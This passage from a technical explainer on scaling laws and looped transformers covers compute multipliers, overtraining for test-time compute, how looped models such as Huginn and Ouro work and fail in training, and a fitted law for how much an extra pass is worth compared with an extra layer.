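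Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the real limit in training is the number of optimisation steps. In ordinary training each step uses new text, so the effects of more steps and more text are hard to tell apart. If Liu and Gore are right, a large and varied dataset would support many more steps than its token count suggests. Their argument does not yet explain why small models overfit after many passes over the same data.

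### Cheap inference

The compute-optimal model takes the least compute to train to a given loss, but a smaller model can take less compute overall once it is used enough. In the example at 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the formula predicts that a model half the optimal size could reach the same loss with 2.5 times as many tokens, which would take 26 per cent more compute to train. The smaller model needs half as much compute for each token it then reads or writes, so its total compute is lower after about 33 billion tokens of use.

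The saving has a limit. A model a quarter of the best size would need 18 times as many tokens and 4.5 times the training compute to match the original model's loss. A model smaller than about a seventh of the best size could not match it with any amount of text, because the error from having too few parameters would exceed the original model's entire reducible loss.

The case for small models is stronger when a model gets several attempts at each problem. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, add a term for the number of attempts, k, to Chinchilla's law:

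L(N, D, k) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β) + G·k^(−γ).

G and γ are new fitted constants, unrelated to those above. Training uses 6ND operations and answering uses 2Nk for each token position. Each has a fixed budget, so a model half the size gets twice as many attempts. Roberts and colleagues fitted the law to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. At equal training and inference budgets, their best overtrained model beat the best Chinchilla-style one on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a 37-million-parameter model with about 27 attempts scored 50 per cent, while a 455-million-parameter model with two attempts scored 27 per cent. The smaller model had trained on about 3,000 tokens per parameter.

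These scores count a question as solved if any attempt is right. This measure suits problems whose answers a program can check, such as code with tests, but it overstates the benefit when someone has to pick the right answer out of 27. All the models were also tiny by current standards. Still, the experiment shows that the best way to train a model depends on how much compute it will use when it answers.

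### Mixture of experts

A mixture of experts uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it can store more without using more compute per token. Its scaling law therefore needs a term for the total number of parameters or for the fraction in use.

Hoffmann and colleagues describe an early scaling law for mixture-of-experts models, from 2022, in which the benefit of more experts shrank as models grew. The law was based on models that all trained on the same number of tokens, which may have understated the gains at large sizes. Unlike a mixture-of-experts model, which adds parameters without a proportional increase in computation, a looped transformer does more computation with the same parameters, so its scaling law needs a term for the number of passes.

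### The compute multiplier

A compute multiplier measures the distance between two loss curves in units of compute. Suppose that, after tuning, an old method follows L = E + K₁·C^(−γ₁) and a new one follows L = E + K₂·C^(−γ₂). The new method reaches some loss with C₂ operations. The old method needs C₁, where

K₁·C₁^(−γ₁) = K₂·C₂^(−γ₂).

The multiplier is the ratio of the two:

M = C₁/C₂ = (K₁/K₂)^(1/γ₁) · C₂^(γ₂/γ₁ − 1).

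If the exponents are equal, the last factor is 1 and M is the same at every scale. If the new exponent is larger, M grows with compute.

Gopher, for example, used about 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP, and the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 2.00 nats for it. A model with the best split of parameters and text would reach the same loss with 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, so the better split had a multiplier of 2 at that scale. Czech and colleagues make the same calculation for Llama 3. They find that the common method of fitting a parabola to the loss curve at each compute budget would have led Meta to use about 60 per cent too many tokens, wasting 6.5 per cent of the largest model's training compute, worth $1.4 million.

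Small differences in loss correspond to large compute multipliers. With γ at 0.178, a method that removes 5 per cent of the reducible loss has a multiplier of 1.3, and one that removes 10 per cent has a multiplier of 1.8. The same difference in loss also corresponds to a larger multiplier as models improve. An advantage of 0.01 nats is equivalent to 8 per cent more compute at 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, but about 45 per cent more at Chinchilla's scale, where little reducible loss remains. Besiroglu and colleagues give E, the irreducible loss, a standard error of 0.03 nats, which is three times that advantage. A multiplier that seems to grow with scale may therefore reflect a small error in the estimate of E.

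### Does architecture change only the constant?

For years, the usual view was that a better design lowers K, while the exponent comes from the data or from something that all these networks share. Kaplan's finding that a transformer's shape hardly matters supported this view. So did the Muon optimiser, a newer training method that Liu and Gore describe as giving a constant-factor speedup over the standard one with a similar exponent.

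*Algorithmic progress in language models* assumed this view in its main estimate, which was that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 90 per cent interval of 2 to 22 months. But versions of its statistical model that let the exponents vary predicted unseen results almost as well, so the paper could not rule out changes in slope.

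Liu and Gore offer a theory of why the exponents should stay fixed. They argue that the error from limited training falls as D^(−1/3) because of the function that turns a model's outputs into probabilities. The error from limited width falls as 1/width because the model has to store more concepts than it has dimensions. The error from limited depth falls as 1/depth because layers perform similar computations whose errors average out. For a well-proportioned model, the width and depth errors together fall as N^(−1/3), and the frontier falls as C^(−1/6). The measured exponents of 0.348, 0.366 and 0.178 are close to these predictions. In rival theories, the exponents come from the statistics of language, and in some they also depend on the architecture.

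Liu and Gore hypothesize that looped transformers keep the same exponents and change the constants, mainly the one for depth, as long as the mechanisms hold. In their theory, depth accounts for one sixth of the reducible loss at the best allocation. Even if looping removed that part entirely without extra compute, with width and data unchanged, the multiplier would be about 3 at every scale. The multiplier grew with scale in the earlier change from LSTMs to transformers, which is a reason to test the hypothesis on looped models.

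### From loss to performance on tasks

A model's loss on its training distribution is a good guide to how well it predicts other kinds of text. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books, Wikipedia and web pages, and the losses fell in parallel with the loss on the training distribution, whatever the model's depth.

Performance on particular tasks is less regular. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of a large and varied text collection, and its average score on MMLU, a set of exams in 57 subjects, was 67.6 per cent, compared with Gopher's 60.0. It did better than Gopher in 51 subjects, the same in two, and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. These exceptions may be noise. The comparison also cannot show how depth affects task performance, because both models had 80 layers and differed in width and training data.

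Roberts and colleagues model average accuracy as an S-shaped function of loss. The same fall in loss adds almost nothing to the accuracy of a model that fails nearly every question, a lot to one in the middle of the range, and little to one near the top. Accuracy on a test can therefore jump suddenly even when loss follows a smooth scaling law.

Two models with the same loss can also differ in how they respond to fine-tuning and how much they gain from repeated attempts. Roberts and colleagues cite evidence that heavily overtrained models are harder to fine-tune, and in their own experiments fine-tuning somewhat reduced the best amount of overtraining. The gain from repeated attempts depends on how a model's successes are spread across questions. A model with a 50 per cent chance on every question and a model that always solves half of them and never the rest both average 50 per cent on a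 single attempt. With ten attempts per question, the first would solve about 99.9 per cent, while the second would still solve half.

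## How does a looped transformer work, and why might extra passes help?

Many looped transformers have opening layers that run once, a shared block that runs several times for each token, and closing layers that run once. Chinchilla's law has no term for r, the number of passes through the shared block.

### One forward pass

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a looped model named Huginn from two opening layers, four shared layers and two closing layers. It predicts a token in five steps:

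1. The opening layers run once and turn each token into a list of 5,280 numbers, the embedded input e.
2. The model fills a second list of the same length, the state s₀, with random numbers.
3. A learned matrix combines e with s₀, and the four shared layers turn the result into a new state, s₁.
4. The model repeats step 3 with s₁ in place of s₀, then with s₂, until it has made r passes. The parameters stay the same, and e comes in again before every pass.
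5. The closing layers run once and turn the last state into a probability for every possible next token.

The model receives the input again before every pass, so the state does not have to preserve it. Geiping and colleagues compare the loop to gradient descent, which improves an estimate in steps and needs the data to set the direction of each one. Starting the state from random numbers encourages the model to settle on the same result wherever it begins.

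The Ouro family of models uses a simpler design, sending the state through the entire stack of layers four times without re-injecting the input (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*).

Looping also lets early layers use what late layers computed for earlier tokens. In an ordinary transformer, early layers can get that information only through the text the model writes. If layers 3 to 18 of the 20-layer example form the shared block, every token starts the second pass with the results of layer 18 from the first, so layer 5 can use those results on the second pass.

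If N_once parameters run once and N_rec parameters run r times, the model performs about

2(N_once + r·N_rec)

operations per token. The 20-layer example has 0.2 billion parameters outside the loop and 0.8 billion inside it, so going from four passes to eight raises the cost from 6.8 billion operations to 13.2 billion. Huginn has about 2 billion parameters outside the loop and 1.5 billion inside. With 32 passes it performs 2 × (2 + 32 × 1.5) = 100 billion operations per token, as many as an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters, and each token goes through 132 layer computations.

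Looping saves parameters, but not time or working memory. The passes must run one after another, and *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that standard software stores a separate set of attention data for each pass. Raschka's article on looped transformers describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs 22 layers twice and needs as much memory for attention data as a model with 44 different layers. Its developers tried sharing the data between the two passes, which halved that memory but made the model worse.

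### From the Universal Transformer to current models

The idea is almost as old as the transformer. In *Universal Transformers* (2018), Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues wanted to combine the transformer's speed with the strengths of recurrent networks, which were better at tasks such as copying strings longer than any in training. They applied one block repeatedly to every token, adding a signal that marked the current pass. Unlike an LSTM, which reads a text in order, the Universal Transformer carries its state from pass to pass rather than from token to token, so it can process all the tokens of a training text in parallel.

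The model could also vary the number of passes per token. After each pass, it computed a stopping probability for each token, and it stopped updating a token once that token's probabilities added up to a threshold. On bAbI, a set of questions about short stories, tokens received an average of 2.3 passes when the answer depended on one fact, 3.1 when it depended on two and 3.8 when it depended on three. However, learned stopping made translation slightly worse.

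Later researchers often kept the shared layers and dropped the learned stopping. *Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt* (2024) traces learned stopping to 2016 work by Alex Graves and lists ALBERT, a language model from 2020, among the designs that left it out. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) quotes a 2021 judgement that Graves's method was "notably unstable" and sensitive to the setting that balances accuracy against compute.

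Looping fell out of favour for language models because a looped model predicts text less well than an ordinary model that uses the same compute per token. Interest returned in 2025, when Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn on 800 billion tokens and Zhu and colleagues trained Ouro on 7.7 trillion.

### Training the loop

A developer must first choose how many passes to use in training. Nanbeige always uses two. Geiping and colleagues drew the number at random for each training step, averaging about 32 but occasionally much higher, so that Huginn would work with different numbers of passes. All the chips used the same number within a step, because otherwise most would have had to wait for the one making the most passes.

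In *Parcae*, Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) drew a separate number of passes for each text sequence in a batch. This change cut a 140-million-parameter model's loss from 8.99 to 3.38 nats when the model ran a single pass, but hardly changed the loss when it ran eight.

Backpropagation can cover all the passes or only the last few. Covering all of them requires storing or recomputing the intermediate values of every pass. Geiping and colleagues backpropagated through only the last eight. The opening layers still learned from every training step, because their output enters each of those eight passes.

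This shortcut reduces the compute needed for training. With 32 passes and full backpropagation, Huginn would need about 300 billion operations per training token (6 × 50 billion). With backpropagation through eight passes, the forward pass takes 100 billion operations and the backward pass takes 4 × (2 + 8 × 1.5) = 56 billion, for a total of 156 billion. Recomputing some values to save memory adds to this total, and Geiping and colleagues estimate that training uses close to the compute of an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model. A comparison at equal training compute therefore depends on how many passes the backward pass covers.

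Ouro revives learned stopping. After each pass, a small gate estimates the probability that a token stops there, given that it has not already stopped. Suppose the gate gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 after the first three passes. The cumulative probability of stopping is then 0.10 after one pass, 0.37 after two and 0.75 after three. With a threshold of 0.5, the model uses the prediction from the third pass.

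Such a gate tends to end up always choosing the last pass if it is trained on prediction loss alone. Later passes usually predict a little better, so training shifts probability towards them, which gives them more of the training signal and improves them further. Zhu and colleagues prevent this by adding a loss term that favours spreading probability over several passes. In a second stage, they freeze the rest of the model and train the gate to continue when the latest pass has reduced the loss by more than about 0.005 nats. Stopping early saves compute only if the software skips the remaining passes, and according to Raschka, the published Ouro code appears to compute all four before it picks one.

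### Why the state can grow or collapse

A small distortion in one pass can become a large one when the model repeats the same computation. Prairie and colleagues write a pass as

h_(t+1) = A·h_t + B·e + R(h_t, e).

Here h_t is the state after t passes. The matrix A sets how much of the old state carries over, B sets how much of the input comes in, and R stands for the attention and feed-forward steps.

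Leaving out R makes the behaviour easy to work out. Suppose the state is a single number that starts at zero, and each pass multiplies it by a and then adds 1 from the input. After 32 passes the state is 9.7 if a is 0.9, 32 if a is 1, and 201 if a is 1.1. After 100 passes it has levelled off at about 10 if a is 0.9, but it is still growing in the other two cases, at 100 if a is 1 and about 138,000 if a is 1.1.

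For a full state, the spectral radius of A, the size of its largest eigenvalue, plays the role of a. Designs that add the input to the old state fix the radius at 1, while designs like Huginn's, which combine the two with a learned matrix, allow it to rise above 1 during training. In experiments by Prairie and colleagues, the runs that diverged had learned a spectral radius of 1 or more, and the runs that converged had stayed below 1. They then designed a model to keep the radius below 1. It trained successfully at all five learning rates they tried, up to 0.001, while the unconstrained model succeeded only at the lowest, 0.0002.

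That is good evidence for the explanation, but the linear analysis leaves out R, which performs most of the computation in a real model. Prairie and colleagues also saw sudden jumps in loss late in training, which they removed by normalising the input.

Training can also fail without the state growing. In Geiping and colleagues' first large run, each pass mixed information between tokens until every token had the same state. The second run recovered from this, but its predictions were equally good with 1 pass and with 32, because the model had learned not to use the incoming state. The third run avoided both problems with a different arrangement of normalisation steps and a lower learning rate. Neither problem had appeared in small models, where every type of normalisation worked.

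Backpropagation repeats the same multiplications in reverse, so the training signal can grow too. Zhu and colleagues suspect this caused the loss spikes they saw when Ouro made eight passes, which they reduced to four after 3 trillion tokens. They also found that looped models needed lower learning rates than ordinary models with the same number of parameters, so comparing the two at the same learning rate may put one at a disadvantage.

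### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Suppose a text lists 1,000 shuffles of five cups and asks for the final order. Following the shuffles one at a time takes 1,000 steps. It is faster to combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, which leaves 500 shuffles after one round, 250 after two, and one after ten. Each round uses the results of the previous round, so it needs its own layers. A model with a fixed number of layers can't complete all the rounds if the list is long enough.

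In terms of complexity theory, a fixed-depth transformer that answers without first writing out intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results agree on this limit. Most researchers believe that the shuffling problem lies outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

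In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove that a looped transformer can solve two such problems if the number of passes grows with the logarithm of the input length. One is recognising regular languages, which covers any task that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do while reading from left to right, such as tracking the cups. For an input of n symbols, a block of eight layers can do this when run log₂ n times and followed by nine closing layers. The same parameters work at every length, and doubling the length takes only one more pass.

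The other problem is deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. The first pass finds all pairs of points that are at most two steps apart, the second finds pairs at most four steps apart, and each later pass doubles the distance. The construction needs few layers, but for a network of n points it adds n³ blank tokens as working memory, which is about 2.1 million for 128 points.

Extra width is a poor substitute for depth on these problems. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a fixed-depth model stays within TC⁰ even if its width grows polynomially with the input length.

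If each layer has its own parameters, the construction for regular languages needs 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers for an input of n symbols, where the brackets mean rounding up. A 32-layer transformer could therefore handle up to 64 symbols, and an 80-layer one up to 262,144. In principle, leading models are already deep enough for this problem at most practical lengths. Looping would provide the same depth with fewer parameters.

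Merrill and Sabharwal also trained non-looped transformers to track shuffles of five objects, and measured the longest sequence each could follow with 95 per cent accuracy. Their fitted curves give about 23 shuffles for a model with 6 layers and a width of 512. Doubling the width raises that to about 30, while increasing the depth to 24 layers instead raises it to about 310. These figures come from the best of several training runs at each size.

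If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, a logarithmic number of passes cannot solve every problem that an ordinary computer solves efficiently. For example, it would not be enough to evaluate an arbitrary logical circuit, because each gate may depend on the output of the one before it.

### Loops compared with written reasoning

Chain of thought can compute more than a loop of this kind if the text is long enough, and with no limit on length it lets a transformer simulate any computer program. But for the same number of steps, a loop can do more, because it updates every token at once while chain of thought adds one token at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer that writes only a logarithmic number of steps stays within TC⁰.

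*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) represents a computation as a network of operations. The number of passes a looped model needs grows with the network's depth, while the number of steps written in a chain of thought grows with the network's total size. For example, adding 1,024 numbers in pairs takes 1,023 additions, but these form only ten levels. A looped model could therefore finish in about ten passes, while a chain of thought would write about 1,023 intermediate results.

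Xu and Sato found a similar pattern in small trained models. A looped model evaluated arithmetic expressions with 99.4 per cent accuracy after four passes, while a chain of thought reached 82.5 per cent with 64 steps. The chain of thought did better on edit distance, the least editing needed to turn one string into another, scoring 94.8 per cent with 64 steps while the looped model scored 90.7 per cent with eight passes.

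Counting steps makes the loop look more efficient than it is, though, because a pass over the whole text takes far more computation than writing one token. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) proves that a slightly larger looped model can reproduce m steps of chain of thought in m passes. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 1,000 steps of reasoning, the construction passes 2,000 positions through the block 1,000 times. A chain of thought processes each of those 2,000 tokens once, so it uses about a thousandth of the computation. Xu and Sato defend counting steps on the grounds that chips can process many tokens in parallel during a pass, which makes the waiting times comparable.

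A written chain of thought can also use randomness, which a loop's passes do not, however many there are. A model usually picks each written token at random from its predicted probabilities, so a chain of thought can carry out randomised algorithms, such as sampling to estimate how many solutions a problem has. Xu and Sato prove that this makes some counting problems easier for chain of thought than for looped models, assuming that randomness helps with approximate counting at all.

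A model can combine looping with written chain-of-thought reasoning. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) constructs a model that fits L steps of reasoning into each written token by making L passes. With ten passes per token, 1,000 steps of reasoning take 100 written tokens instead of 1,000, and the context the model has to keep also shrinks tenfold. The proof assumes that the model's memory already holds the input in the right arrangement, and does not count the work of putting it there.

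### Reusing layers on reasoning problems

Theory does not settle whether one block can replace several different ones after ordinary training. Saunshi and colleagues tested this by comparing a k-layer block run L times with an ordinary model of kL layers. The two use the same compute per token, but the ordinary model has L times as many layer parameters.

One of their tasks, p-hop induction, requires a model to follow a trail backwards through a string of letters. Start at the last letter, find the most recent earlier copy of it, and move to the letter just after that copy. This is one hop. The answer is the letter reached after p hops. Take p = 4 and the string

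b c d b c d a c b a.

The last letter, in position 10, is *a*. The previous *a* is in position 7, so the first hop leads to position 8, which holds *c*. The previous *c* is in position 5, so the second hop leads to position 6, which holds *d*. The previous *d* is in position 3, so the third hop leads to position 4, which holds *b*. The previous *b* is in position 1, so the fourth hop leads to position 2, which holds the answer, *c*.

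A looped model can do better than one hop per pass. It first finds every position's one-hop destination in parallel. Each position then looks up its destination's destination, which gives two hops, and the next lookup gives four.

| Starting position | Letter | After 1 hop | After 2 hops | After 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | b | 2 | none | none |
| 6 | d | 4 | 2 | none |
| 8 | c | 6 | 4 | none |
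| 10 | a | 8 | 6 | 2 |

Position 10 finds its four-hop destination by looking up the two-hop destination of position 6. Every round after the first uses the same instruction, so one set of parameters can serve them all. Saunshi and colleagues prove that a single layer can solve the problem in ⌊log₂ p⌋ + 2 passes, where p is the number of hops and the brackets mean rounding down, so 32 hops take seven passes.

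Their trained models did well on this task, on adding three-digit numbers, and on synthetic mathematics problems made up of chains of symbolic arithmetic. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | One layer, run once | One layer, looped | Ordinary model of equal depth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 numbers | 0.0 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 12 |
| p-hop induction, 32 hops | 49.0 | 99.5 | 99.6 | 6 |
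| Synthetic mathematics | 24.5 | 73.2 | 73.2 | 8 |

On these tasks, repeated passes helped nearly as much as new layers. But all three tasks require repeating the same operation many times, which favours a loop, and the models were tiny.

### Reasoning steps and stored facts

Ordinary text also requires knowledge of facts, which a model has to store in its parameters. Zhu and colleagues trained small models on artificial facts and found that looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits per parameter. A second pass lets a model combine what it has stored again, but doesn't increase how much it can store. In the same experiments, looping did help with questions that required combining several facts.

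Saunshi and colleagues found a similar split when they trained language models with about a billion parameters on 250 billion tokens. Closed-book questions test recall, while open-book questions come with a passage that contains the answer. Scores are average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Loss (nats) | Closed-book questions | Open-book questions | Mathematical word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
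| 12 layers, run once | 2.10 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 |
| 12 layers, run twice | 2.07 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 |
| 24 different layers | 2.00 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 |

Running the 12 layers a second time closed about a third of the gap in loss between the 12-layer and 24-layer models, a similar share of the gap in recall, and more than half of the gap on open-book questions. On word problems, the 12-layer model run twice beat the 24-layer model. This result may be partly due to chance, since eight layers run three times scored 28.4 and four layers run six times scored 24.8, both below the 24-layer model.

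Part of the gain on reasoning questions may not need a loop. Saunshi and colleagues also trained a 24-layer model with a penalty that pushed successive blocks of four layers to have similar parameters. The penalty hardly changed the model's loss but raised its score on word problems from 29.3 to 36.4 per cent. The model used no more compute per token than the ordinary 24-layer model, so the gain must have come from the similarity between layers.

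### What a model can express and what training finds

Training may never reach the parameters these theorems describe, and many of the proofs use simplified versions of attention. Saunshi and colleagues reported the best of three runs on addition because they wanted to know what the models could do. Xu and Sato had to train some of their looped models on easier problems first.

A looped transformer can learn when to stop, but it may not run more passes when a problem needs them. In the Universal Transformer, the average number of passes rose with the number of facts a question required. But *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* describes a model of the same type that barely increased its number of passes when test problems needed more depth than those in training. When asked whether a path connected two points in a network, the model did no better than chance if the path had eight or more steps.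 The study then replaced learned stopping with a number of passes set from outside the model.

Zhou and Lu conjecture that long hidden computations may be hard to learn because training doesn't directly correct the intermediate steps. When a model makes many passes per token, training on next-token prediction checks only the result, whereas training can correct every step of reasoning that a model writes out. They have not tested this conjecture.

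Ordinary pretraining may therefore produce a loop that refines predictions without reasoning step by step. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) examined Huginn's internal states while it did arithmetic without writing out its working, and found little evidence of a structured chain of intermediate results. Huginn also solved many more school mathematics problems when it could write out its reasoning. The study's methods could have missed reasoning that does not translate into words.

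## At equal compute, is another pass worth as much as another layer?

An extra pass through a layer takes as much arithmetic as an extra layer, but only the extra layer adds parameters. To test looping fairly, researchers therefore have to state what they hold equal. The usual choices are the number of parameters, training compute, and depth, meaning the number of layer computations each token goes through.

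The choice can determine which model does better. For example, suppose a looped model has two opening layers, a shared block of four layers that runs four times, and two closing layers. Each token goes through 20 layer computations, as in the 20-layer example, but the model stores only eight layers, or 0.4 billion parameters. The table compares it with ordinary models of the same width, using the corrected Chinchilla formula and counting the four passes as worth 1.9 separate blocks, a value explained below. The losses are only a rough guide because the formula and the 1.9 come from different experiments.

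| Model | Parameters | Layer computations per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, 8 stored layers | 0.4 billion | 20 | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.78 |
| Ordinary, 8 layers | 0.4 billion | 8 | 20 billion | 0.5 × 10²⁰ | 0.84 |
| Ordinary, 8 layers, more text | 0.4 billion | 8 | 50 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.74 |
| Ordinary, 20 layers | 1.0 billion | 20 | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.71 |

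The looped model beats the eight-layer model trained on the same text, but it used 2.5 times as much compute. With equal training compute, the eight-layer model can train on 50 billion tokens, and it then beats the looped model. The 20-layer model, which matches the looped model in both depth and training compute, performs best. A developer short of memory or text may still care most about the comparison at equal parameters, but that comparison can't show whether looping saves compute.

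### Measuring the worth of a pass

Schwethelm and colleagues trained 116 models that all put each token through 20 layer computations. The ordinary models had 20 different layers. The looped ones had two opening layers, two closing layers and, between them, a shared block of eight layers run twice, four layers run four times or two layers run eight times. The researchers used six compute budgets, from 4.64 × 10¹⁷ to 2.15 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget, they varied model width and trained the narrower models on more text to find each design's best split between parameters and tokens. They also checked that the designs worked best at nearly the same learning rate.

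They then fitted one law to all the runs:

L = E + A·(N_once + r^φ·N_rec)^(−α) + B·D^(−β).

As before, N_once parameters run once and N_rec parameters run r times. The sum in brackets is the effective parameter count, the size of an ordinary model that would reach the same loss on the same text. If φ were 1, r passes would be worth r separate blocks, and all four designs would have the same loss at equal compute. If φ were 0, extra passes would not lower the loss.

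The best fit was φ = 0.46, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.41 to 0.53. Four passes through a block are therefore worth 1.89 separate blocks (4^0.46). The second pass adds the equivalent of 0.38 of a block, the fourth 0.23 and the eighth 0.16.

| Passes | Layers in shared block | Stored parameters, relative to ordinary model | Effective parameters, relative to ordinary model | Loss at largest budget (nats) | Loss gap across the six budgets (nats) |
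|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 100% | 100% | 2.311 | none |
| 2 | 8 | 61% | 75% | 2.340 | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| 4 | 4 | 41% | 58% | 2.362 | 0.05 to 0.08 |
| 8 | 2 | 31% | 46% | 2.403 | 0.09 to 0.12 |

To derive the figures for four passes, suppose an ordinary 20-layer model has 1 billion parameters, or 50 million per layer. The looped version stores eight layers, which have 400 million parameters, and a matrix of about 10 million that feeds the input back in before each pass, for a total of about 410 million. Its four opening and closing layers count once, adding 200 million effective parameters, and its four shared layers count 1.89 times, adding 378 million. The total is about 580 million, or nearer 600 million if the input matrix is included. The looped model should therefore perform like an ordinary model with 580 million parameters, but it takes as much compute to train as one with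 1 billion, because every token still goes through 20 layer computations.

Under this law, loss depends only on the effective parameter count and the number of tokens, so an ordinary 580-million-parameter model would reach the same loss as the looped model on the same text with 58 per cent of the compute. Looping four times at this depth therefore has a compute multiplier of 0.58, which under this law is the same at every scale.

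Schwethelm and colleagues tested the result on one much larger pair of models, trained on 47 billion tokens with about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP each, roughly 20 times their largest earlier budget. The model that made four passes used about 3 per cent more compute but trailed the ordinary one by 0.061 nats, a gap within the range of the smaller runs. They also repeated the four smaller budgets with depths of 18 and 24 layers. Combined with the 20-layer runs at those budgets, these gave φ = 0.47 across 240 runs.

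### What raises and lowers φ

The exponent φ applies to one model design and one way of training it. To see how much φ would change, Schwethelm and colleagues varied the design and the training method in turn, repeating the experiment at the four smaller compute budgets. The original setup gave φ = 0.45 at those budgets.

The change in training was truncated backpropagation, the shortcut that Geiping and colleagues took with Huginn. The backward pass covered only the last half of the passes, which saved about 30 per cent of the compute per training token. The researchers used the saving to train on more text, which lowered the loss. But φ also fell, to 0.38, so each pass was worth less. A likely reason is that the shared block no longer gets direct feedback on what it does in the early passes. With two passes, it gets direct feedback only on the second. The best model for a given budget also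 became wider, so it would take more compute to run.

With hyperconnections, the model carries two versions of its internal state from pass to pass, and learns how much of each to feed into the shared block and how to add the block's output back to them. In a four-pass model, this takes only 32 extra parameters and replaces a much larger input matrix. Hyperconnections raised φ to 0.65, and two-pass models matched or beat the ordinary model at some budgets. The extra parameters are far too few to explain the gain, which more likely comes from better transfer of information between passes. However, the ordinary models did not have hyperconnections, which might have improved them too. Schwethelm and colleagues expect that adding them to the ordinary models would change φ only modestly.

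A pass can also be worth more on some tasks than on average text. Schwethelm and colleagues refitted the law to each model's loss on the correct answers to two kinds of question.

| Measured on | φ, original method | φ, truncated backpropagation | φ, hyperconnections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Factual questions without a passage | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Questions about a passage | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

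With hyperconnections, another pass helped nearly as much as another layer on questions about a passage. The intervals are wide. For the original method, they run from 0.55 to 0.85 on these questions and from 0.50 to 0.70 on factual ones. Results on mathematical word problems and simple reasoning tasks were too noisy to fit, so the experiment doesn't show whether looping does better on the problems where theory suggests extra depth should help most.

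### Ouro and the claim of parameter efficiency

Zhu and colleagues' result sounds very different. They report that their Ouro models, which make four passes, match ordinary models two to three times their size. The table gives percentage scores from before the final fine-tuning for reasoning. BBH contains hard reasoning questions, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MATH500 contains competition mathematics problems.

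| Test | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| BBH | 71.0 | 71.0 | 80.5 | 77.7 |
| GSM8K | 78.9 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| MATH500 | 82.4 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 |

Ouro's claimed gains are in parameters, and they are compatible with a φ well below 1. Ouro runs its entire stack of layers four times, so a φ of 0.46 should make it perform like an ordinary model 1.9 times its size. Gains of two to three times correspond to a φ of 0.5 to 0.8, which overlaps the values that Schwethelm and colleagues found with hyperconnections or on particular tasks. Four passes also take about four times the compute of one, so per token, Ouro 1.4B does about as much arithmetic as an ordinary model with 5 billion parameters, and Ouro 2.6B about as much as one with 10 billion.

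Comparisons with other companies' models can't isolate the effect of the loop, because the training data also differ. Ouro trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, Qwen3 on 36 trillion, and Google's Gemma 3 4B on 4 trillion. Counting every pass, training took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP for Ouro 1.4B, 9 × 10²³ for Qwen3 4B and 1 × 10²³ for Gemma 3 4B. Gemma scored higher than Qwen3 on MATH500, 68.6 to 59.6, with about a ninth of the compute, so training data and methods can outweigh compute on this test. Ouro's last stage of pretraining included more than 20 public collections of questions and answers, many with worked reasoning, which may have raised its mathematics scores.

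The kinds of tests on which looped models lead are more informative than the size of the lead. In controlled experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that looping helps a model combine facts but not store more of them. Ouro does best on mathematics and reasoning, while the larger Qwen3 models still lead on MMLU, which relies more on knowledge. After fine-tuning for reasoning, Ouro 1.4B solved 65.0 per cent of problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 61.3 for Qwen3 4B. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 45.5 to Qwen3 4B's 54.5.

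### Replacing the lost parameters with experts

Sharing layers at a fixed depth removes parameters. Restoring them in an ordinary dense model takes more compute, but in a mixture of experts, a developer can restore them by adding experts. If looped models perform worse at equal compute only because they have fewer parameters, a looped mixture of experts with its parameters restored should match its unlooped counterpart.

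*SMELT* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared looped and ordinary models while matching compute per token, total parameters and the memory needed for attention data. One ordinary model had 12 layers, a width of 1,280 and 192 experts per layer. The looped version ran its middle six layers twice, for 18 layer computations. To offset the compute of the extra six, the researchers reduced the width to 1,056, which also made each expert smaller. They then raised the number of experts to 288 per layer. The looped model had 0.4 per cent more parameters and used 2.9 per cent more compute per token than the ordinary one.

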